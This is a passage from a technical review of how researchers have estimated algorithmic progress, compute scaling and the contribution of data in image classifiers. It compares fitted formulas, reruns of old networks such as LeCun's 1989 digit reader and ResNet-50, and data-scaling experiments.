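The slope of such a fit is hard to interpret. Thompson and colleagues expected the field as a whole to gain more from each extra operation than any single family of networks, because the field also benefits from new ideas. But when compute is measured in operations per image, the exponent is 12.3 for the EfficientNet family and 12.2 for the field, while the NASNet family appears to do far better at 5.3. The researchers suspect that a low exponent often means that a family's smallest members are poor. Scaling up a NASNet at the rate implied by its exponent would have beaten the best published accuracy by more than two points, which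 nobody had done.

### Choosing the accuracy target

Erdil and Besiroglu's main criticism of Hernandez and Brown is that the result depends on the accuracy target. As evidence, they cite halving times that shrink from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%.

Those figures probably come from their formula. Solving it for the compute needed to reach accuracy $P$ in year $t$ gives

$$\ln\frac{\text{compute}}{4.7 \times 10^{17}} = \frac{\sigma^{-1}\!\bigl(P/\sigma(D_t)\bigr) - \alpha_1 - \alpha_{\text{year}}(t-2012)}{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}$$

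and putting in the estimates for the first year after AlexNet yields halving times of 7.6 months at 60% and 6.5 months at 80%, close to the published values. The term $\sigma(D_t)$ acts as a ceiling on accuracy. For networks trained on the 1.28 million ImageNet images it stood at about 86% in 2012 and rose by roughly 0.2 points a year. Near the ceiling, even a tiny rise saves a vast amount of compute.

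If the ceiling didn't rise, every target would have the same halving time of about eight months. The tenfold variation between targets therefore comes entirely from $\beta_{\text{year}}$, a coefficient that Erdil and Besiroglu could not distinguish from zero (its interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089).

Hernandez and Brown tested for the same problem by repeating their measurement at ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. EfficientNet-b1 reached that level with a tenth of the compute that ResNet-50 had needed four years earlier. The compute needed therefore halved every 17 months, compared with every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy. These results show no trend, but they cover only two targets, both of which researchers had reached without extra data.

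A low target also fails to explain why Hernandez and Brown's rate is slower. Erdil and Besiroglu offer it as one of two reasons, but at 60% accuracy, about AlexNet's level, their own formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's figure. Harder targets may still widen the gap between designs, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of language models, and the vision results cover too narrow a range to rule this out. Repeating the calculation at many performance levels, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does for language models, could address this.

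### Which networks count

The second reason Erdil and Besiroglu give concerns re-implementations of old networks, which they excluded from their data, arguing that a rerun benefits from better software without anyone noticing. Graphics-card libraries have improved a great deal, so retraining AlexNet with newer ones produces a better network than the 2012 original and makes later progress look smaller.

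Faster software does reduce training time and cost. In DAWNBench, a contest for training a network to a set accuracy quickly and cheaply, some of the gains came from upgrading to a newer version of the software. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. Only changes that alter what the network learns, such as the better initial weights they mention, could distort their count, so software speed can't explain much of the gap between 16 and nine months.

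Without reruns, each network also enters the data with the training recipe of its own year, so when a later network does better, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from its design and how much from its recipe. Recipes can matter as much as designs. Leavitt's *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* reports training an ordinary ResNet-50 up to seven times faster than standard baselines by changing only how it trains. The claim comes from a company that sells training services, but the design hadn't changed since 2015. MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* benchmark separates recipe from design by fixing the network, the data and the target accuracy, so entrants can compete only on the training algorithm.

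Each analysis also treated networks found by automated search differently. Hernandez and Brown included EfficientNet but not the compute used to find it. Thompson and colleagues added the compute used in the search to the training compute. Erdil and Besiroglu left out searched networks because they expected such networks to scale differently, which excluded the kind of network that set Hernandez and Brown's final record.

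### What the calendar year absorbs

In both fitted formulas, the year term covers every improvement that the other inputs don't explain, including whatever researchers learned from exploratory runs. Those runs also used compute, so some of the improvement attributed to the year may be an indirect effect of compute.

Errors in the compute estimates bias the results in the same direction. Random errors in an explanatory variable make its effect look weaker than it is. Because compute rose year by year, the estimated effect of the year then includes part of the effect of compute. Such errors are certain to exist, because Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed that chips ran at 30% of their rated speed when they had to estimate compute from training time.

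Because compute budgets grew over time, the fit can hardly separate progress due to time from progress due to scale. If researchers adopt a design only once budgets are large enough for it to work well, the formula attributes the gain to the year, although the idea may be older. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for language models. A small test by Karpathy, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite, points the same way in vision. A miniature vision transformer did badly when given only the compute of a 1989 network.

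### Later estimates

Work on AI forecasting still relies on these studies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) takes its figure for computer vision from Erdil and Besiroglu, a halving time of nine months with an interval of 4 to 25 months. *GATE* also uses their rate, expressed as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Neither adds new measurements in vision.

OpenAI planned to continue Hernandez and Brown's measurement and opened a public repository, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), for new efficiency records in image recognition and translation. As of early 2025, it had not been updated since 1 June 2020, a few weeks after its launch. The retraining evidence for vision therefore ends with EfficientNet in 2019. The fitted evidence extends to the vision transformers of the following years but becomes less and less informative about ImageNet alone,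 because the best networks had begun to train on images from outside ImageNet.

### Starting the count at AlexNet

All these estimates start with AlexNet and so leave out the jump in 2012, as Hernandez and Brown concede. They did not try to calculate how much compute older methods would have needed to match AlexNet, which they thought less tractable. They warn that the factor of 44 "may strongly underestimate" algorithmic progress in image classification over the period. They think the first appearance of a capability might represent an efficiency gain of 100 times or more. For example, they suggest that scaling up an early game-playing network until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more.

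In the estimate of 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute, algorithms contributed 20% on a logarithmic scale. An extra factor of 100 for the 2012 jump would raise their share to 38%. The 2012 entries and the earlier Fisher vector results imply a factor between 450 and 30 billion, which would raise the share to between 43% and 68%. Moving the start of the count back by one contest therefore changes the result more than the exclusion rules or the choice between the two fitted formulas do.

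Those larger shares hold only if Fisher vectors are the right starting point. Starting from a 1989 convolutional network would credit algorithms only with the differences between that network and AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula can't give that share, because it starts in 2012 and its data include no older networks.

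## Old networks retrained with modern methods and hardware

Researchers can also retrain a network from before 2012 with later methods to see how well it does. In 2022, in the best-known case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, a set of course notebooks based on his experiment, describes the 1989 network as possibly the earliest real-world application of a network trained end to end with backpropagation. In earlier networks, people had tuned some of the weights by hand.

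### The 1989 digit reader, change by change

LeCun's network had 9,760 weights and needed about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps per image. His group trained it for 23 passes over 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels, which took three days on a Sun workstation. If each multiply-and-add counts as two operations and training takes three times as many operations as a forward pass, the run took about $6 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP. Training AlexNet took roughly seven million times as much computation.

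Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop processor, some 3,000 times as fast as the original. It misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in the 1989 paper. The faster machine can't explain the difference, since it did the same amount of arithmetic. The original digits are lost, so Karpathy used shrunken images from MNIST, a later collection. He also had to guess how the 1989 group had chosen the starting weights and which connections it had left out. Another copy, *LeCun 1989 CNN*, had an error of 4.19%.

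Karpathy then changed the copy step by step without enlarging the network. In the table, each of the first five rows after the original also includes the changes listed above it.

| Version | Training images | Passes | Test error | Misread, of 2,007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 23 | 5.00% | 102 |
| Copy | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% | 82 |
| Standard modern loss function | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% | 87 |
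| AdamW, a newer training algorithm | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% | 72 |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% | 32 |
| Copy with more data, old methods | 50,000 | 100 | 2.74% | 54 |
| More data and all the new methods | 50,000 | not given | 1.25% | 24 |

The new methods alone cut the errors of Karpathy's copy by about 60%. Most of the gain came from training on shifted images and from dropout, which both reduce overfitting. The effects of the loss function and AdamW could be partly noise, because with only 2,007 test digits, an error rate near 4% is uncertain by about 0.4 points either way. Rectified units, which were very important for AlexNet, made little difference when Karpathy put them into the original network on their own.

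Karpathy found that more computing by itself, in the form of extra passes through the same images, did not substantially improve the old recipe. But the new methods needed those passes, which he estimated would have stretched the 1989 run from three days to almost 12. He also concluded that more data would have been an effective way to improve the system in 1989, though someone would have had to label it. That conclusion leaves out the training time. A hundred passes through 50,000 images would have meant processing 30 times as many images as the original run did, which would have taken about three months on the same workstation.

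Four of the results cover each combination of old or new methods with a small or large dataset, so they allow a direct calculation of shares that most published studies have to estimate with a formula. Switching to both the new methods and the large dataset lowers the error by 2.84 points. Data accounts for 12% of this if the methods change first and 48% if the data changes first, which averages to 30%. This calculation gives compute no separate share because both changes came with longer training.

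Karpathy thought that further gains would probably have to come from a larger network, and that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement rather than a result, because he never trained a larger network. His measurements count against the claim that computing power was sufficient, since more of it did not improve the old recipe's results, though he tested this only for a network of fixed size. His results also suggest that, on this small task, people could have got much better results from the machines of 1989 than they did.

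### Why a small transformer did badly

Karpathy also built a miniature vision transformer with roughly the same number of weights and operations as the 1989 network, and it could not match the convolutional design. Erdil and Besiroglu interpret this as a sign that some algorithmic progress consists of adapting to larger computing budgets. Some methods are better at any scale, as quicksort is better than bubble sort. Others have a large overhead and are better only on big problems. If one method takes $aN$ operations on a problem of size $N$ and another takes $bN^2$, the first takes fewer only when $N > a/b$. Someone whose computer can't handle problems that large is better off with the second method, even if the first is newer.

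The small dataset probably hurt the transformer too. A convolution has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn much of this from examples. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) note in *Scaling MLPs* that vision transformers are harder to train on small datasets. Karpathy's transformer was short of both compute and data, so we can't tell from his test which shortage mattered more.

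A rerun at the old scale therefore shows no gain from the transformer, although the same design produced large gains once budgets and datasets had grown. Karpathy left out residual connections and normalisation layers because he expected them to matter only in much larger networks. His 60% covers only the algorithmic progress that was useful at the scale of 1989.

### A new recipe for ResNet-50

ImageNet networks are a better guide to the progress that the published estimates try to explain. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the 2015 ResNet-50 design and changed only the training. The researchers blended pairs of training images or pasted part of one into another. Because the resulting images could show two things, they trained the network to predict whether each category was present instead of choosing one. They also used newer image distortions, a newer optimiser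 and a smooth learning-rate schedule.

The paper gives three training recipes of different lengths. The relative compute in the table is calculated from the number of epochs and the training image size.

| Recipe | Epochs | Compute, relative to 2015 | GPU-hours | Top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original paper, 2015 | 90 | 1 | not given | 75.3% |
| Standard software library | 90 | 1 | not given | 76.1% |
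| Short | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 78.1% |
| Medium | 300 | 3.3 | 220 | 79.8% |
| Long | 600 | 6.7 | 440 | 80.4% |

The short recipe trains on smaller images and so does about 43% less arithmetic than the original. It still beats the library version by two points, and more compute can't explain that gain. Another published recipe, designed for a vision transformer, trains ResNet-50 for 300 epochs, as the medium recipe does, but reaches only 78.4%, which is 1.4 points lower. The long recipe adds another 2.3 points over the short one, with about 12 times the arithmetic. Wightman and colleagues also added more regularisation (measures against overfitting) to the longer runs, so this second gain isn't due to compute alone.

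The improvement is smaller outside ImageNet. After fine-tuning on other datasets, the networks trained with the long recipe beat the library version by 0.7 points on photographs of animals and plants and by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, where both scored above 98% and had little room to differ. The small gain on animals and plants suggests that part of the 4.3-point gain on ImageNet is specific to that benchmark, on which people had refined these techniques for years.

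Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, raised the accuracy of the larger ResNet-200 from 79.0% to 82.2% with better training, then to 83.4% with two small changes to the architecture. Training therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gain. The pattern was the same in video classification, where training methods added 4.0 points and the same two architectural changes added 0.8.

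In "Revisiting ResNets", the measured effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes were added. Raising the number of epochs from 90 to 350 lowered accuracy by half a point because the network overfitted. The longer run became useful only after regularisation was added, so it would probably have shown a gain if it had come last. Adding dropout also lowered accuracy, by 0.3 points, but then reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it by 1.5 points. The same reduction lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in a ResNet-200 without the other regularisation. Regularisation is therefore a strong complement to both longer training and lower weight decay.

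### How much of the architectural progress survives

Published results pair each network with the training recipe of its own year, so new architectures can get credit for gains that came from better training. Wightman and colleagues trained many newer designs with their long recipe, so their results can be used to measure how much of the gain came from training. The five designs in the table need 4.0 to 4.6 billion operations per image, about as many as ResNet-50. The figures are each design's lead over ResNet-50 in top-1 accuracy.

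| Design | Lead with earlier published results | Lead with the same long recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S (vision transformer) | 3.7 points | 0.2 points |
| RegNetY-4GF | 3.3 points | 1.1 points |
| ResNet-50-D | 3.2 points | 0.3 points |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 0.6 points | −0.4 points |

On average, the lead shrinks from about 2.5 points to 0.3. However, the recipe was the best one Wightman and colleagues could find for ResNet-50, so the comparison favours that network. They showed this with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 won by 79.9% to 79.6% with the recipe tuned for it, but lost by 79.2% to 80.4% when both networks used a recipe tuned for DeiT-S. If each network gets its own best recipe, the transformer leads by half a point, far less than its lead of 3.7 points over the library version.

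Architectures differ more in how much compute they need. Before the reruns, EfficientNet-B0 was slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 with a tenth of the operations per image. With the long recipe, ResNet-50 reaches 80.4% accuracy, and EfficientNet-B2, which matches it, needs about a quarter of the operations. Some, but not all, of the efficiency gain attributed to EfficientNet's design therefore came from the training recipe.

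This saving in operations did not make the network faster. On the same Nvidia V100 card, EfficientNet-B2 processed 30% fewer images per second than ResNet-50. Bello and colleagues found a larger gap in training, where their rescaled ResNet used 1.8 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B6 for the same 84.0% accuracy but trained 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPU chips. They explain that EfficientNets move a lot of data for each calculation, so memory access limits their speed on modern chips. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving, which EfficientNet achieved, is measured in operations, so it probably overstates how much time the newer design saves.

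More recent work has measured the effect of outdated baselines directly. Model zoos are public collections of trained networks with a stored accuracy for each. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compares stored accuracies with those of freshly trained controls for 19 CIFAR-100 targets and fits

$$\Delta_{\text{fresh}} = 0.214\,\Delta_{\text{stored}} - 0.019$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain over each kind of baseline. Only about a fifth of an apparent gain survives retraining, and one apparent gain of 9.0 points turned into a loss of 3.9. The fit is loose, with a correlation of 0.43, and comes from a single training protocol, so the exact fraction may not hold elsewhere.

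A better architecture sometimes helps more than a better training recipe. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model proposes both. Tuning the recipe improved the first proposed architecture on all six tasks, but searching for a better architecture helped far more on five of them. When trained with the recipe of an earlier search method, the final architectures beat that method's own on four of the six tasks. These results probably differ from those for ResNet-50 because ResNet-50 was already a very good design for photographs, whereas the six tasks include unusual ones, such as predicting fluid flow, for which a first proposal leaves more room for improvement.

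### The plainest network with modern data

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so rerunning it can't show whether older architectures only lacked resources. Bachmann and colleagues tested the oldest kind in common use, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer. A convolutional layer is a special case of such a fully connected layer. For example, a fully connected layer that computes two outputs from an image of two rows and three columns has 12 independent weights. A convolution that slides a two-by-two filter across the same image fixes four of them at zero, because each output depends on only four of the six pixels, and the other eight share the filter's four values. An MLP has to learn any such structure from the images, and it would learn equally well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way.

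Bachmann and colleagues trained some MLPs on each benchmark alone and pretrained others on about 12 million labelled ImageNet pictures before fine-tuning them on the benchmark. The table gives their top-1 accuracy, with ResNet-18, a small relative of ResNet-50, for comparison. The pretrained network has 124 million weights.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet contest set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
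| MLP, 100 epochs | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| MLP, altered images, 5,000 epochs | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Larger MLP, pretrained on 12 million images | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| The same, averaged over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5% | 82.6% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-18, no pretraining | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

On small images, a plain network with enough data matched a convolutional network trained only on the benchmark's own images. On ImageNet, the plain network was still 18 points behind the convolutional network and 11 or 12 points behind AlexNet. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that it struggled to locate off-centre objects, which would explain why averaging over crops helped so much. They also shrank all images to 64 by 64 pixels, which makes ImageNet harder.

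The pretraining run was large by the standards of 2012. Its 124 million weights, 12 million images and 800 epochs imply about $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, or 15 times the training compute of AlexNet, with about nine times as many images. One modern graphics card can do this in about four days. At that scale, the extra compute and data did not make up for the plain architecture, though they might at a larger one. The networks' error fell as a power law in compute, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.35 depending on how error was measured. The plain architecture was limited mainly by data. The most efficient way to use ten times as much compute was to increase the images about 4.5-fold and the weights only 2.2-fold, whereas language models do best when both grow equally.

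The training method mattered here too. An MLP pretrained on 12 million images without altered copies reached 69.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with altered copies, reached 75.4%. Bachmann and colleagues also modernised the networks with residual connections and layer normalisation, which they needed for reliable training at every scale, and used an optimiser published in 2023. The experiment therefore shows how well the old connection pattern performs with modern training, but it provides little evidence of how an MLP of the 1980s would have done with modern resources.

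### Modern methods on old machines

Other people have reversed the experiment and run recent designs on old computers. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports on a hobbyist who trained a transformer on a PDP-11, a minicomputer of that decade. dbrll's project page, *ATTN/11*, describes a single-layer network written in assembly language. According to daily.dev, it fits in 32 KB of memory and finishes training in 350 steps and five and a half minutes. The program uses whole-number arithmetic and precomputed tables, and replaces the Adam optimiser, which needs extra memory, with learning rates tuned by hand for each layer. In *MacMind*, hammer32 trained a transformer with 1,216 weights on a 1989 Macintosh to learn a fixed reordering of a short list.

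These projects show that the mathematics of a transformer doesn't require a modern chip, but not that a transformer would have been useful at the time, because they use toy tasks and networks smaller than LeCun's digit reader. Karpathy's modernised digit reader is better evidence that modern methods would have been useful then, since the task was a real one and the run would have finished within 12 days on the original workstation.

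In *24 Hours on an Old Consumer GPU*, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein ran a more demanding version of the test on language modelling. They tried to match BERT, a 2018 language model, using later techniques and one day on a single graphics card of BERT's generation. But a card from 2018 is far more powerful than anything researchers had in the 1990s, and none of these studies trained a network on ImageNet within the limits of that decade.

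### The cost of finding the recipe

A rerun of an old network counts only the computation used in one successful training run. The experimenter already knows from decades of published work which changes are worth trying. The researchers of 1989 did not, so they would also have needed computation for the failed attempts.

Karpathy's five runs on the small dataset, from the copy to the version with dropout, add up to 209 passes through the images. These would take about 14 minutes on his laptop and 27 days on the 1989 workstation. The total leaves out his unsuccessful attempts, including weight normalisation and the transformer. A group that needed 100 attempts of three days each to find the same combination would have needed one workstation for most of a year. As late as 1993, a single full training run of a digit reader at Bell Labs could take three weeks. Researchers there saved time by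 comparing designs on small subsets of the data, although the best design on a subset is not always the best on the full set.

Developing and testing the modern ResNet recipe took far more computing than using it does. With the medium recipe, changing only the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.005 raised accuracy from 78.2% to 79.9%, about three times the gain from the new loss function, and finding that value meant trying several. Wightman and colleagues also trained the network 100 times with different random numbers to measure how much the result varies by chance. At 220 GPU-hours per run, this took about 22,000 GPU-hours, while someone using the finished recipe needs only one run.

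Some of these recipes also depend on the hardware of their time. The long and medium ones process 2,048 images per step and use 22 GB of memory on each of four cards, whereas AlexNet's cards had 3 GB each. Smaller batches would fit on older cards, but the other settings would then need retuning. The gain from such a recipe counts as algorithmic in reruns because the architecture and images stay the same, but its developers needed fast machines to run the many trials it took to find it.

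## Experiments that vary the amount of data

The reruns of old networks changed the method but mostly kept the images the same. Researchers have also done the reverse, training one kind of network on datasets of very different sizes. These experiments can measure the effect of the amount of data, which the ImageNet contest could not because every team had the same images.

### From one million images to 300 million

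Between 2012 and 2017, graphics cards got faster and networks got deeper, but most image classifiers still trained on the million or so ImageNet pictures that AlexNet had used. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested what a much larger collection would add, using JFT-300M, a set of 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them are wrong. The researchers trained ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on the whole collection and on random subsets. They then fine-tuned each network to label and locate objects in photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection test.

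The table gives some of their COCO scores, out of 100. The number of steps for the 30 million images is calculated from the full run.

| Training images | Passes through them | Training steps | COCO score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 million (ImageNet) | 150 | 5 million | 34.5 |
| 30 million (JFT) | 4 | about 3.6 million | 31.9 |
| 300 million (JFT) | 1.3 | 12 million | 35.0 |
| 300 million (JFT) | 4 | 36 million | 36.8 |

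Sun and colleagues found that the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the dataset size between 10 million and 300 million JFT images, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. One tenfold increase added 4.9 points.

However, every network made four passes through its images, so ten times the images also meant ten times the training steps. On the full collection, tripling the steps with the same images raised the score by 1.8 points. If shorter runs gain at the same rate, ten times the steps would have added about 3.8 points, leaving only about one point for the extra images. The ImageNet row also suggests that extra images added little. The JFT network trained on 250 times as many images for only 2.4 times as many steps, and it beat the ImageNet network by half a point. But ImageNet's labels are cleaner, and Sun and colleagues thought they had underestimated the effect of data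 because they had based their training settings on experience with a million images.

The gain in image classification was smaller. Pretraining on JFT and then fine-tuning on the contest images raised top-1 accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%, or about 0.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in images.

Only large networks benefited much from more data. Replacing ImageNet with JFT improved the COCO score by 1.9 points for the 50-layer ResNet and by about 3 points for the 152-layer one. An earlier group had trained AlexNet- and VGG-style networks on up to 100 million Flickr photographs and seen detection scores level off. Sun and colleagues suspect that those networks were too small, though the Flickr photographs were also less varied and had noisier labels. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. The smallest models gained nothing from extra images,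 while the largest still improved when the dataset grew from one billion to three billion images.

The four passes through JFT's images took two months on 50 graphics cards, or about 3,000 card-days, compared with 10 to 12 card-days to train a single AlexNet.

### Error curves in images, speech and text

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the effect of data more systematically. They split each training set into random subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the network size that worked best on each subset. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time. In every field they tried, the error followed a power law like the one for compute, with the number of training examples $M$ in its place:

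$$E \approx a\,M^{-b}$$

The last two columns of the table are calculated from $b$.

| Task | Error measure | $b$ | Cut in error from 10× the data | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 67% | 4× |
| Images | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% | 9× |
| Speech | Character error | 0.299 | 50% | 10× |
| Translation | Error per word piece | 0.128 | 26% | 225× |
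| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600× |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 14% | 36,000× |

Cross-entropy measures how little probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. It can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the last two rows are a poor guide to what would happen with thousands of times more data. Even so, extra data clearly improved results more in images and speech, the two fields where deep learning broke through, than in text.

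Suppose a network trained on 80 images per category gets 60% of test pictures wrong. With 800 images per category and a suitably larger network, its error would be $60\% \times 10^{-0.309}$, or about 29%. This is within the range that Hestness and colleagues tested, which went up to 800.

The power law holds only above a minimum amount of data. With fewer than about 25 images in each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the networks did no better than guessing, an error of 99.9%. The minimum also depends on the method, since badly tuned networks sometimes did no better than guessing even with more data than that. With enough data the curve must flatten out, if only because some test labels are wrong, but Hestness and colleagues didn't reach that point on any real task.

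The power law can't safely be extended to a different kind of data. The JFT experiment began with a top-1 error of 22.5%, and an exponent of 0.309 would predict an error of about 4% after a 250-fold increase in images. The measured error was 20.8%. The power law applies when the added examples are of the same kind and the network grows with the data, but JFT has different categories and many wrong labels, and the network stayed the same size.

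Better designs lowered the curve of error against dataset size without changing its slope. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent for predicting words, and a newer optimiser cut the error in predicting characters by about 5% at every dataset size. If this held generally, the effects of data and method would multiply, and their shares of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale of error, would not depend on which came first. It may not hold for larger changes in design. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale, though they measured scale by compute rather than data.

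### Why data and compute are hard to separate

Each additional example costs operations, and making good use of it takes a larger network, which costs more operations per example. Hestness and colleagues found that the best number of weights for images grew as $M^{0.573}$. If the number of passes stays the same and the cost per image is proportional to the number of weights, training compute $C$ grows as

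$$C \propto M \times M^{0.573} = M^{1.573}$$

If the network also grows to the best size for the data, training on ten times as many images takes about 37 times as much compute. For predicting words, ten times as much data takes about 49 times as much compute, because the best network size grew as $M^{0.69}$, where $M$ is the amount of training data.

The same runs therefore also give a scaling law in compute. Substituting one formula into the other gives

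$$E \propto C^{-0.309/1.573} = C^{-0.196}$$

so ten times the compute cuts the top-1 error by 36%, provided the dataset also grows about fourfold. Someone who plots these runs against the number of images will conclude that data explains all of the improvement, and someone who plots them against compute will conclude the same about compute. The runs can't settle the matter because the two inputs always grew together.

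Over the ranges these experiments covered, data and compute are complements, so increasing only one helps much less than increasing both. Hestness and colleagues trained speech networks of fixed size on up to 11,940 hours of recordings, the same collection that trained Deep Speech 2. A network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours, and one with 6 million weights at about 860 hours. The Berkeley network of 1998 had 2.5 million weights and 142 hours of speech, so it probably had close to the most data that a network of its size could use, although its design was different. In the ResNet reruns, data was the limit instead, and longer training alone made the network overfit.

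### Better data instead of more data

All these experiments measure data by the number of examples, but examples also differ in quality. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress in language models comes from better training data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having practically the same architecture and training set-up. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which was larger and closer to the skills that benchmarks test. He bases his argument on experience in the field, not on measurements. To test it, he suggested training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data with the same compute, and said he would bet heavily that the data matters more.

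In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and text and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the new data raised scores as much as 12 times the compute would have, and the new recipe as much as 3.7 times. Across all 49 combinations, a statistical model that added a fixed effect for the recipe to a fixed effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent.

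The compute savings don't combine as neatly as the scores. Patel and Han report that both changes together give a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. That is far less than the 44 times they would give if their separate gains of 12 and 3.7 multiplied. One possible reason is that the newest recipe on the newest data needs less than $10^{18}$ FLOP to reach the target, and some of the newer techniques do little at such a small scale. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain if it changes first and 52% if it changes last. That is at least half in either order, but "mostly data" describes the first figure better than the second.

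Patel and Han name several reasons why the result might not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Much of the work on model design also went into making very large training runs possible, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit. The choice of tests also matters. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions.

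At larger scales, the best evidence comes from *DataComp-LM*, in which Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran 416 experiments with models of up to 7 billion weights, varying only the dataset. Changing the details of the model that filtered the text moved accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, from 35% to 44%. Datasets ranked similarly at small and large scales, which suggests that data quality matters for larger models too. A 7-billion-weight model trained on their best dataset beat Llama 2 by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute, although the two models also differed in other ways.

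Gundlach and colleagues read the same study as evidence that data quality has mattered only moderately. Most of its older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. The exception is the dataset that Li and colleagues built themselves, for which they claim a tenfold gain. The factors of three and 12 conflict less than they seem to, because the first compares datasets from before 2024 and the second compares a 2019 dataset with one from 2025. Including the newest filtered datasets in the first comparison brings the two estimates close together, though they come from different tests and scales.

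Gundlach and colleagues measure efficiency by how well a model predicts text. This measure can't be used to compare datasets because the result depends on which text the model has to predict. In a discussion of Millidge's essay, one of the researchers stressed that their work doesn't show that better data explains the gap between their estimate and the 22,000-fold gain from published results. Commenters there expected better data to improve benchmark scores much more than text prediction. If they are right, Millidge's claim is stronger for progress on benchmarks than for the algorithmic progress that these studies measure.

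Other estimates of the effect of data quality are rougher. As a sanity check, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 into factors of 8 for better data, 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms and 2.5 for other optimisations, but these are guesses that fit the total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says only that most software progress "might actually be due to data quality improvements".

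### What the small data share for images leaves out

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that data contributed 10% to 15% of the progress in image classifiers. They measure data by the number of images, not their quality, so any gain from cleaner labels or a more useful mix of subjects counts as algorithmic progress.

Separating better data from better algorithms is probably not a large problem for the years right after AlexNet, when the leading networks all trained on the same 1.28 million images. The main ambiguity is augmentation, since cropping, recolouring and blending images could count as either. The problem matters more for later networks, which trained on much larger datasets that their makers had also filtered. To build JFT-300M, for example, Google began with more than a billion image-label pairs and kept 375 million labels. ResNet-101 scored higher on COCO after training on 1.2 million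 ImageNet images than after training on 30 million from JFT, so the number of images is a poor measure of a dataset's value.

The formula also implies that extra images help a small network nearly as much as a large one, but in the experiments small networks gained little or nothing from them. Some of the gain that the formula assigns to compute may therefore come from large networks being able to use data that small ones could not.

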